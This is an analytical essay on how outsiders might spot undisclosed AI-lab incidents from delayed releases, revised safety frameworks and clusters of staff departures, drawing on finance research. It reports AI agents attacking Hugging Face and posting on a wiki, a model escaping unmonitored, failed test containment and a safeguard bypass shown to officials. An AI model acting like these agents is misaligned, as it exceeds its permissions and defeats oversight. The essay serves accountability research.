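To call a release late, an outsider needs an expected date, preferably one written down in advance. The simplest guide is the developer's past release schedule, but developers have been releasing models more often. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted 12 flagship releases from seven developers in 2024, an average of one per company every seven months, and 23 in the first half of 2026, an average of one every eight weeks. An outsider who relied on the 2024 average would have missed almost any delay in 2026.

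The choice of average also matters. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) estimates how often each developer advances on a set of benchmarks, using medians so that developers with few releases don't distort the result. But even a median is unreliable for a single company with only a few recent models.

Company statements are more useful when they give a date, but most are vague. Two days before Astra's launch, OpenAI said only that it planned to make the model available "soon".

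Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, turn such hints into probabilities. In mid-August, traders on Polymarket's *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* (2026) gave Astra a 13% chance of public release by the end of the month, 40% by 15 September, 78% by 30 September and 89% by the end of October. Interpolating between these figures gives even odds at about 19 September, roughly two weeks after Astra's actual launch on 3 September. The market was small, with about $161,000 traded, and traders mostly had the same public hints as everyone else. Another market, Kalshi, had a contract that paid a dollar if Astra came out before October. By 2 September, after OpenAI had said "soon", that contract was trading at 98 to 99 cents, according to Hari's *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (2026).

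Some traders may have inside information. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are trying to stop employees from betting with confidential information. If employees do so anyway, the odds of a release could fall before the company announces a delay. The drop would then reflect inside information more than forecasting, but outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

A model can reasonably be called late if it misses an announced date, or if it is still unreleased by the date an outsider had thought it 90% likely to be out. The delay is unexplained if the developer's stated reason doesn't account for it. By this standard, an outsider using Polymarket's mid-August odds would have waited about eleven weeks, until the end of October, before calling Astra late. Most of the hidden incidents we know of from 2026 became public in less time than that after the developer learned of them.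 A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but many more false alarms. At 50%, about half of all models would count as late even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

### OpenAI's Astra

The delay of OpenAI's Astra model is the best documented of 2026. OpenAI announced the slowdown on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, the company had concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and stated that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration that it planned to delay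 the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

On 18 August, OpenAI revealed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later placed the pause after the Hugging Face incident, so it probably began in late July and ended before the public heard of it. The only earlier hint came at the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August, when an OpenAI employee mentioned "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

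The large run restarted on 28 August. On 3 September OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited group of organisations and then to paying subscribers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The next day Reuters published its report on the German wiki.

#### Was cyber capability the real reason?

The stated reason for the August slowdown was Astra's hacking ability, and there is good evidence for it. OpenAI's framework already committed the company to slowing down at the Critical level. In later tests, Astra built a working attack on a hardened browser and, in another exercise, found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking features at launch. This restriction makes sense if the company was worried about hacking, but it would not stop OpenAI's own agents from posting on a wiki.

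OpenAI was less clear about the training pause. In its post of 18 August, the company cited both Astra and the Hugging Face breach as reasons for slowing down. The same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused training after the breach to harden its systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

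The wiki might have contributed, since tighter network controls and better monitoring would help prevent a similar case. But the Hugging Face breach, which was already public, and Astra's test results were enough to explain the slowdown, so an outsider in August had little reason to infer a further, hidden incident. Treating the delay as suspicious would have risked punishing OpenAI for being careful.

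An outsider who suspected a hidden incident would have been right, because OpenAI was keeping quiet about the wiki, but this was probably a coincidence. In the invented example of 100 quarters, two of the five postponements in incident quarters had ordinary causes and would have happened anyway. Astra's postponement looks like one of those. This is one reason to be wary of simple tallies, which would count it as a success for the signal.

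#### The delay that the dates don't show

Release dates alone would not have shown an outsider any delay. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to software developers on 24 April, and *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) dates GPT-5.6 to 9 July, 76 days later. Astra followed after 56 days, a gap 20 days shorter, even though OpenAI had deliberately slowed it down. OpenAI may have planned to release it even sooner, but if ordinary intervals differ by 20 days, an outsider couldn't detect a two-week pause from the dates.

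### Launches during known silences

OpenAI launched Astra while it was still keeping quiet about the wiki incident. Reuters, quoted by Willison, reported that executives were dealing with the fallout from the July breach at the time. They evidently didn't think the incident was a reason to hold the model back. Whether a model is safe to release and whether to disclose an old incident are separate decisions, so a company can fix a problem and launch a model without disclosing what happened.

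Anthropic and Google also released models during periods when they appear to have been keeping an incident quiet.

| Developer | Unpublished incident | Period of silence | Releases in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Contractors' unauthorised access | From April, probably until at least late July | Claude Fable 5 on 9 June; Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June |
| OpenAI | German wiki | Probably 21 June to 4 September | GPT-5.6 on 9 July; GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
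| Google | Breaches during Irregular's tests | Probably late July to about 18 September | Update to its leading model in the week of 3 September |
| Anthropic | January breach | August to 9 September | Update to its leading model in the week of 3 September |

All three companies announced new or updated models in the first week of September, when each probably knew of an incident it had not published.

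OpenAI released GPT-5.6 one day after its agents began their main attack on Hugging Face, and 18 days after visitors from the company probably first saw the wiki. A version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack. OpenAI had not discovered the attack at the time of the release, so it could not have delayed the release in response.

These cases are a limited test. When developers release a flagship every eight weeks or so, most silences of this length will include a launch, and some of those launches may have come later than planned. Still, if known incidents usually froze releases for two months, the last column should have some gaps. Incidents this serious don't seem to stop launches often, so an on-time launch is very little reassurance.

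A change in what a company says about pausing may be more informative than a delayed release. On 14 August, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. On 1 September, Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic had temporarily paused some AI training. Anthropic had found the January breach in August, so the breach may have led to the pause. But the pause covered only some training, and Anthropic had been publicly handling three similar breaches since July, so the timing is weak evidence by itself.

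### Delays with ordinary causes

OpenAI twice postponed another model in the summer of 2025, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run. It was due the following week when Altman delayed it the second time, indefinitely, saying that OpenAI needed "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports. He said OpenAI could not take the model back once people had downloaded it. The project's head at OpenAI said that the model was already very capable but that the bar for an open model was high.

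This delay was easy to see because OpenAI had set a date, but the reason for it was hard to judge. More safety tests are a sensible precaution before an irreversible release, but a company whose earlier tests had gone badly wrong might give the same reason. For Astra, OpenAI named a specific threshold and later published results that supported its explanation, which is much better evidence that the stated reason was true.

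Other delays had no known connection to safety. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had delayed its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Both explanations came from unnamed people rather than official announcements, but they are plausible because weak performance and unsuitable chips are common problems.

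Business and politics can also delay a release or bring it forward. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to list their shares, and both faced a voluntary federal review whose details were not public. A company might wait for the reviewers, or hurry to launch before a rival.

### Withdrawn models

A withdrawal is much easier to notice than a delay, because users lose something they already had. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and reversed the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them excessively. The company later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before launch. An internal failure caused this withdrawal, but users had already noticed the flattery and complained about it, so they learned little new from the withdrawal.

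Most withdrawals are routine. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and four other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept them available to software developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. But The Decoder argued that GPT-4o could not be operated safely because it was too good at binding people emotionally. A planned retirement can also have a safety motive, so it is hard to classify such cases as simply innocent or suspicious.

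One model withdrawal in 2026 had a cause outside the developer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos model, on 9 June, and users lost access on the night of 12 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon had shown officials a way round the model's safeguards. According to a source at Anthropic, the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Later that day the White House imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July.

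Whether this involved a failed safeguard is disputed. Anthropic's officials argued that the method was fairly simple, worked on other models and did not reveal a flaw in Fable's safety systems. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic had probably not yet disclosed its contractor breach, but nothing connects that breach with the withdrawal. As with Astra, an outsider could have guessed correctly that Anthropic was hiding something but been wrong about why the model was withdrawn.

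In 2026, OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model, which it has not named, after the model played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders had no way of seeing the withdrawal because no customer had ever used the model. Models that are still in testing may be the most likely to cause a serious internal incident, and a developer can withdraw them without outsiders noticing.

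#### Restricted access

A developer that limits a model to certain users from the start has not withdrawn anything, and often has an ordinary safety reason for the limit. Anthropic, for example, first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to people defending computer systems. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to analyse this kind of early release, which gives defenders time to repair flaws while attackers are one model generation behind. In its calculations, the benefit depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, rather than on its absolute capability. Outsiders can infer from such a restriction mainly that the model is good at hacking.

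New limits on an already public model deserve more attention but can be hard to see. Anthropic could route requests that triggered Fable 5's safeguards to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a developer quietly made such safeguards more sensitive after an incident, users would still see the same product name and might notice only slightly worse answers.

#### The missing launch post

OpenAI also published its announcement of Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September and then took it down, and the post was not widely visible again for almost two hours. The company first told *Fortune* that the cause was a bug in its publishing system, then that it was an internet outage, and finally acknowledged taking the post down for a reason it could not disclose (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). OpenAI denied that the reason was related to the performance figures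 in the post, some of which changed that day.

Many ordinary legal or commercial problems could explain two hours of confusion. The changing explanations are stranger than the gap, and a reporter could reasonably have asked about them, but they don't indicate any particular kind of incident.

### Late reports in finance

Finance researchers have studied a similar question for decades, with far better data. Companies listed on US stock markets must file quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) by fixed dates. A company that misses a deadline must notify the SEC within one business day and explain why. It then gets 5 more days for a quarterly report or 15 for an annual one.

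In *Did Accelerated Filing Requirements and SOX Section 404 Affect the Timeliness*, Impink, Lubberink and colleagues (2012) examined 38,414 annual reports for 1999 to 2006 and found that 9% were late. Among 1,178 firms that reported serious weaknesses in their internal financial controls, 51% filed late. The two figures don't cover exactly the same years, and the overall late rate was higher in 2004, at 14%, so firms with serious weaknesses were roughly four to six times as likely to be late as the average firm. That is only an approximate likelihood ratio, but it is well above the 2.5 in the invented example of the postponed model. A ratio of five would raise the probability of a hidden problem from 10% to about 36%.

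Investors treat late financial reports as bad news. Bartov, DeFond and Konchitchki (2012), in *Capital Market Consequences of Filing Late 10-Qs and 10-Ks*, studied 2,115 late filers between 2000 and 2008. Share prices fell by an average of 2.93% when a company announced a late quarterly report and 1.96% for a late annual one. Within two years, 16.2% of the late filers had stopped trading for reasons other than a merger, compared with 6.9% of other companies.

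The researchers suggest that the fall is larger for quarterly reports because trouble with an easier report points to a deeper problem. Quarterly reports are easier because they contain less information and auditors don't have to check them. If the same is true of AI, an unexplained delay to a minor update would be more worrying than a delay to a flagship model. Nobody seems to have tested this.

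The reason a company gives for a delay also matters. Delays that companies blamed on accounting problems lasted 41 days on average, more than three times as long as the others. Impink and colleagues found that share prices fell by 1.44% when a company gave no meaningful explanation. *No news is bad news* (2010) found that prices also fell after boilerplate reasons, but rose after reasons that seemed legitimate. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Missing SEC Filing Deadlines Affects a Company's Stock Value*, 86% of late filers promised to file within the extension, but their share prices still fell, and fell further if they later broke the promise.

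Some companies did hide the real reason for filing late. The SEC (2021) charged eight companies whose late-filing notices did not mention that they expected to correct earlier accounts. It found them by looking for notices that were soon followed by corrections. Two years later it brought five similar cases, in which the corrections came 3 to 21 days after the notices, according to WilmerHale's *Recent SEC Enforcement Activity Serves as a Reminder* (2023). The penalties in those five cases were only $35,000 to $60,000 each.

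An AI release has no legal due date, and developers generally don't have to explain a delay. Earnings announcements are similar in that companies have some freedom to choose the day. *Time Will Tell* (Johnson and So, 2018) found that companies that scheduled their announcements later than expected went on to report worse news than those that scheduled them earlier. Share prices did not reflect this until the announcement. In *Is There News in the Timing of Earnings Announcements?* (Livnat and Zhang, 2015), buying shares in companies that moved their announcement earlier and betting against those that moved it later returned 2.56% over the following months. That figure comes from a summary published by the company that supplied the data, which had an interest in the result.

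An estimated date can therefore be good enough if past dates were regular. Companies report earnings four times a year, usually at about the same time, so a small change stands out. AI model releases are less regular, since the models vary greatly in size and the intervals between them have shrunk severalfold in two years. Delayed earnings also come out a few weeks later whether they are good or bad, so researchers can check every delay against the results. An AI developer that releases a delayed model doesn't have to reveal whether an incident caused the delay.

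## Sudden changes to published safety frameworks

A rewritten safety framework gives outsiders more to examine than a late release does, because they can compare the old and new versions to see exactly what changed, and the developer usually gives a reason. But developers revise these frameworks often, mostly for reasons unrelated to an incident.

An incident can lead a developer to add a safeguard against a repeat, or to loosen a commitment it has discovered it can't meet. Anthropic (2026) admits in the version history of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it once finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version, in October 2024, loosened the commitment by extending the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. A three-day delay is hardly an incident, but a developer that found a serious hole in its security could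 respond in the same way.

### Finding and sorting the changes

The basic method is to save every version and compare them line by line. Anthropic makes this fairly easy, since it dates each version and publishes marked-up copies of most of its recent changes. For developers that don't, outsiders need web archives or their own saved copies.

Comparing each version of a framework only with the previous one can miss a dropped promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites Anthropic's original 2023 policy, in which the company promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third, ASL-3. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. The company replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The promise had therefore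 lapsed seven months before the release, in a rewrite so extensive that one missing sentence was easy to overlook.

Software can detect changes but is bad at judging them. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors company policies, recorded a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had only replaced a "keep reading" link at the bottom of the page, but anyone counting alerts would have taken the change as a sign of the incident. On 19 August, ConductAtlas flagged OpenAI's safety page, where the layout and some links had changed. It rated both changes as low severity, but somebody still had to read them to see why.

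The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks the major developers' safety policies. Its Watchtower dashboard lists both changes to the policies and apparent violations of them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Listing violations matters because a developer can escape a commitment without editing the policy, and comparing versions would not reveal this. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model "High" for cyber capability, which in the Midas Project's view required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Similarly, xAI had a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a certain test. A week after publishing the rule, it released a coding model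 that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule didn't apply to coding models.

When the text does change, the type of change gives some idea of what kind of incident could be behind it.

| Type of change | What the developer alters | An incident that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold moved | How capable a model must be before stricter rules apply | A safeguard fails in testing, and the developer raises the threshold so as not to need it yet |
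| Scope narrowed | Which threats, models or people the rules cover | A review finds that staff could copy model weights in a way the rules forbid |
| Safeguard added | What the developer has to do | A model gets out of its test environment |
| Commitment dropped | What the developer promises | The developer has broken the promise, or is about to |
| Wording only | How the text reads | Usually none, though a "clarification" can settle an internal argument about whether someone broke the rules |

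A single revision can contain several of these, and developers tend to announce the additions more loudly than the removals.

### Three revisions before the summer of 2026

#### OpenAI, April 2025

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its December 2023 Preparedness Framework. Under the old version, the company would not release a model with more than "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the release of models with "High" capability if their safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The update also moved persuasion out of the framework, added reports on how well safeguards work, and let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attributed the changes to lessons from its own testing and from outside experts.

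Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. The announcement had not mentioned this change.

OpenAI was about to release its o3 model, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, and that is enough to explain when it published the new framework. The timing had looked odd because, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI published it shortly after the newsletter asked why the head of its Preparedness team had quietly left the post. But a spokesperson said the former head had been closely involved in preparing the new version, so the work must have started well before the newsletter's question. No incident that would explain the changes has come to light since.

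#### Anthropic, May 2025

Anthropic's change of 14 May 2025 to one footnote in its ASL-3 security standard is harder to explain away. The standard sets out whom the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. It had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Critics replied that whether it was minor depended on how many employees counted as sophisticated, which could be a large share of the technical staff.

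Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. If the company already met the old requirement, it had little reason to change it. A review before the launch may have found that insiders could access the model's weights, which would count as a failed safeguard and therefore an internal incident. But Anthropic may have met the old requirement with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or decided that theft by insiders had little bearing on the model's dangers. It also described ASL-3 as a precaution, adopted before it was sure that the model needed it.

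Outsiders still don't know which explanation is right. The true reason could easily be mundane, but a narrow loosening of a requirement just before it takes effect is what one would expect to see if a safeguard had failed.

#### Anthropic, February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic's January breach can't have caused the revision, because the company didn't discover the breach until August, but someone who only matched dates could link the two.

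The reasons Anthropic's staff gave are more convincing. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Even without an incident, the company would soon have had to accept stricter rules or change its policy.

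### Revisions from May to November 2026

Readers can compare the revisions with a list of real incidents from these months. The last column shows what the developer had not yet published at the time.

| Date | Developer | Change | Unpublished incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Anthropic | Threshold for chemical and biological weapons revised | Contractors' access, known since April |
| 28 May | OpenAI | New framework for legal compliance | German wiki, probably not yet noticed |
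| 18 August | OpenAI | Rewrite of the Preparedness Framework announced | German wiki, probably known since June |
| 19 October | Anthropic | Policy on the pace of development planned | None known |

Anthropic's May revision has no obvious connection to contractors using its models without permission, and the company was revising its policy about once a month at the time. OpenAI (2026) presented its new document as a response to legal requirements in California and the EU. The agents had started posting on the wiki only four days earlier, and a legal document takes longer than that to write.

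OpenAI's August announcement came 17 days before the disclosure of an incident. But as with the slowdown in training, the Hugging Face breach and Astra's test results were enough to explain it. The breach had exposed a gap in monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Under the rules OpenAI has since adopted, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

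OpenAI played down the connection with the breach, but an unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* described it as the start of a broader change in the developers' thinking. There may also have been an organisational reason. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

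The order of events matters more for early warning. OpenAI paused work immediately after the breach and had extended its monitoring by 7 August, but it did not announce until 18 August that it would rewrite the framework. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It described its safeguards again on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but four months after the breach it had apparently still not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework. Most of the incidents that developers kept quiet in 2026 became public in less than four months.

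Anthropic's documents were no quicker to reflect an incident. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists recent changes to its policy on thresholds, coverage dates, redactions and review. None of them concerned keeping models contained during tests, although on 30 July Anthropic had disclosed three cases where this failed. A loosened requirement could give an earlier warning, because a developer that can't meet a requirement has to change it before the next launch.

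Some changes in the autumn could be mistaken for retreats. On 19 October, ten days after disclosing the false police tip, Anthropic removed a goal about testing its own safeguards from its safety roadmap. It had met the goal almost three months early, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) explains. In the roadmap of the same date, Anthropic promised a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

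On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had given up its commitment to pause nine months earlier, so a dropped commitment is a poor guide to what a company will do. It is too early to know whether an undisclosed incident contributed to the pause.

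Google's seven weeks of silence would again be the best test, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of its framework before and after that period. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for an independent safety index found that Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. But that was on 7 July, probably before Google had heard about the breaches.

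### When the law requires an explanation

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both SB 53 and the EU code of practice. To meet the duty to publish and justify material changes, the company commits to recording them and the reasons for them in a changelog, and to publishing it within the 30 days SB 53 allows. It also commits to reassessing the framework at least once a year, and may consider incidents elsewhere in the industry, among other factors. For models under the EU rules, a serious incident can also require OpenAI to update its Model Report, which documents a model's risks and safeguards.

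These duties may not cover the documents in which developers promise the most. OpenAI keeps its more detailed Preparedness Framework separate from its compliance document. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. A developer with separate documents could rewrite its voluntary promises without changing the text it relies on for compliance.

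A published document can also stay unchanged after an incident because its wording is vague enough to remain accurate. OpenAI's compliance document states that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", which means models run in closed environments with limited outgoing connections. OpenAI could completely rebuild those environments after the Hugging Face breach without needing to edit that sentence.

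Where the duty does apply, an outsider learns nothing from the presence of a reason and has to judge whether it explains the change. Invented numbers show how much this could help. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 quarters had an undisclosed incident. If developers revise their frameworks in 4 of those 10 quarters and in 30 of the other 90, a revision has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If the published reasons satisfy a careful reader in 2 of the 4 cases and 27 of the 30, 2 badly explained revisions remain in the incident quarters and 3 in the others. A badly explained revision then has a likelihood ratio of 6.

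Published explanations for framework changes don't help outsiders detect a hidden incident if developers with something to hide write equally good ones. These developers don't have to lie, since "our models are more capable" is true of almost every revision. They can also call a change immaterial or leave the framework unchanged. Gallagher notes that SB 53 fines are at most $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size.

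### Changed wording in annual reports

The best evidence that edits can reveal hidden trouble comes from finance. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) studied the complete history of US companies' quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014, using four measures of how similar each report was to an earlier one. Buying shares in the companies whose reports changed least and betting against those whose reports changed most earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, beyond what ordinary risk factors would explain. *Beware Changes in Firm Financial Reporting Practices?* (LeCompte) reports that the difference in returns was typically 0.18% to 0.55% a month across the four measures.

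Changes to annual reports also predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies. Cohen and colleagues found that the most informative edits concerned senior executives, lawsuits and risk factors. Share prices reacted only when the news behind the edits emerged later, not when the reports came out. Investors had apparently missed the edits, perhaps because annual reports were more than six times longer in 2014 than in 1995, according to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*

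Cohen and colleagues argue that an active change is informative because companies usually repeat what they reported last time. AI developers have no such habit with safety frameworks. Anthropic revised its policy four times in its first 29 months, then three more times in the next 13 weeks. In the first period, a seven-week silence had roughly a one-in-five chance of containing a revision. In the spring of 2026, every seven-week stretch contained at least one.

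There are also very few frameworks, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only twelve companies that have published one. The finance result is an average over very many reports, and a difference of half a percent a month would not be noticeable in a single company's shares. As with delayed earnings, researchers could also check every edit against later results.

Investors can sue a company that leaves out a foreseeable problem, so companies disclose even tiny details (Harvard Magazine, 2019). AI developers face less legal pressure to be specific, and their compliance documents are vaguer than their voluntary ones.

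The compliance documents may still be the better place to look. Lawyers have good reason to leave the wording alone once it satisfies a regulator, so an unexpected edit to the sections on security or incident response could become a warning sign, much like a new risk factor in an annual report. OpenAI's compliance document has existed only since May 2026, which is far too short a time to test this idea.

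## Clusters of staff departures

Staff departures could reveal an internal incident sooner than a revised safety framework or a delayed release would. Managers and lawyers have to agree on new wording before a framework changes, but an employee can resign without anyone's approval. Departures are hard to interpret, though, because people often leave AI developers, usually for more money or because of a new boss.

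### Why an incident could make people leave

Some employees may quit in protest because they think management handled the incident badly or shouldn't be hiding it. Management may push out whoever it blames. It may also rearrange teams to prevent a repeat, and managers who lose their team in a reorganisation often leave soon afterwards. Staff who have spent weeks of nights and weekends on an investigation may leave because they are exhausted.

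Employees who resign in protest can leave within days of discovering the incident. Those blamed for it usually leave only after an investigation, and exhausted employees tend to stay until the emergency is over. Most of the periods of silence in 2026 lasted between three and eleven weeks, so many of these later departures would have come after the public knew about the incident.

A head of safety or a security engineer would probably hear about a serious incident, so their departure is much more informative than that of a head of sales, who might not. The departure also has to fall within the company's period of silence to count as a sign. Quitting without notice is a stronger sign than staying for another month to hand over the work.

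A large pay rise at a rival is enough to explain why a researcher left, but leaving with no new job and giving up valuable shares months before a share listing suggests a stronger reason to get out. A specific stated reason helps, but most farewell messages are polite and vague, and some leavers have signed agreements not to criticise the company.

### How many people normally leave

The investment firm SignalFire (2025) checked whether people hired by each developer between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If people leave at a steady rate, SignalFire's figures imply that developers lose between about 11% and 20% of their staff each year.

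According to more recent figures from the workforce-data company Zeki, reported by Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures among research and advanced-engineering staff fell from about 12:1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2:1 in the third quarter of 2026.

| Developer | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year | Research and engineering hires per leaver |
|---|---|---|---|
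| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

The last column is not a turnover rate, because it also depends on how fast a company is hiring. The two are related as follows:

yearly loss = yearly growth ÷ (hires per leaver − 1)

A company that doubled its research staff in a year with 22 hires per leaver would have lost the equivalent of about 5% of its initial headcount, while one that grew by 10% with 2 hires per leaver would have lost 10%. DeepMind's ratio of hires to leavers could therefore have fallen sixfold largely because it slowed its hiring.

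None of these figures covers safety staff separately. If safety staff leave at the same rate as everyone else, a group of roughly 65 at OpenAI, or about 115 at Anthropic, would lose one person a month on average.

### How often clusters arise by chance

Suppose a safety group loses one person a month on average, and each person's decision to leave is independent of everyone else's. The number of departures in a month then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent events that occur at a steady average rate. With an average of λ departures, the probability of exactly k is:

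P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

With λ = 1, the group loses nobody in 36.8% of months, one person in another 36.8%, two in 18.4%, three in 6.1%, and four or more in the remaining 1.9%. That last figure alone does not show that four departures in a month are more than coincidence.

But outsiders watch for longer than a month, and the probability that a year contains at least one such month is 1 − 0.981^12, or about 21%. Across five similar companies, the probability of at least one such month in a year is about 68%. A journalist who covers the whole industry should therefore expect an alarming cluster in most years, even if no company has had an incident.

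These figures are for calendar months, but people who notice a cluster rarely care whether it falls within one. If any month-long stretch counts, the yearly probability for a single company rises from 21% to about 43%.

#### When departures are not independent

Staff departures are often not independent of one another. Friends leave together to found a company, and half a team may follow a popular manager who leaves. A large payout can also let many people leave at once. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had recently bought back shares from its employees, and that two former employees said many people had made about $10 million each.

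If people always leave in pairs but the group still loses one person a month on average, the probability of four or more departures in a given month rises from 1.9% to 9%. The probability of at least one such month in a year is 68% for one company, and across five companies it is almost certain that at least one will have such a month.

A cluster is also weaker evidence of an incident when departures are linked. If an undisclosed incident doubles the average rate of departures and people leave independently, the probability of a cluster in a given month rises from 1.9% to 14%, a likelihood ratio of 7.5. An outsider who started at 10% should then put the probability of an incident at about 45%. If people leave in pairs, the probability of a cluster rises only from 9% to 26%, a likelihood ratio of 2.9, and the outsider should go no higher than about 25%.

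An outsider should count separate decisions to leave rather than the number of people who left. For example, four colleagues who leave to start a company together have made something closer to one decision than four.

### OpenAI in July and August 2026

At least seven senior people left OpenAI in about five weeks. The company was probably keeping quiet about the German wiki throughout that period, and the Hugging Face breach became public in the middle of it.

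| Who left | Role | When the news came out | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, formerly head of mission alignment | 7 July | No particular reason, after long thought |
| Fidji Simo | Chief executive of AGI deployment, second to Sam Altman | 9 July | Chronic illness |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | 10 July | Merger of safety and research |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Formerly led safety teams | July | Not known |
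| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | 10 August | None; OpenAI made no announcement |
| Brad Lightcap | Former chief operating officer | 11 August | To "start something new" |
| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | Same week as Lightcap | A change in how OpenAI sells its technology |

#### Before the breach became public

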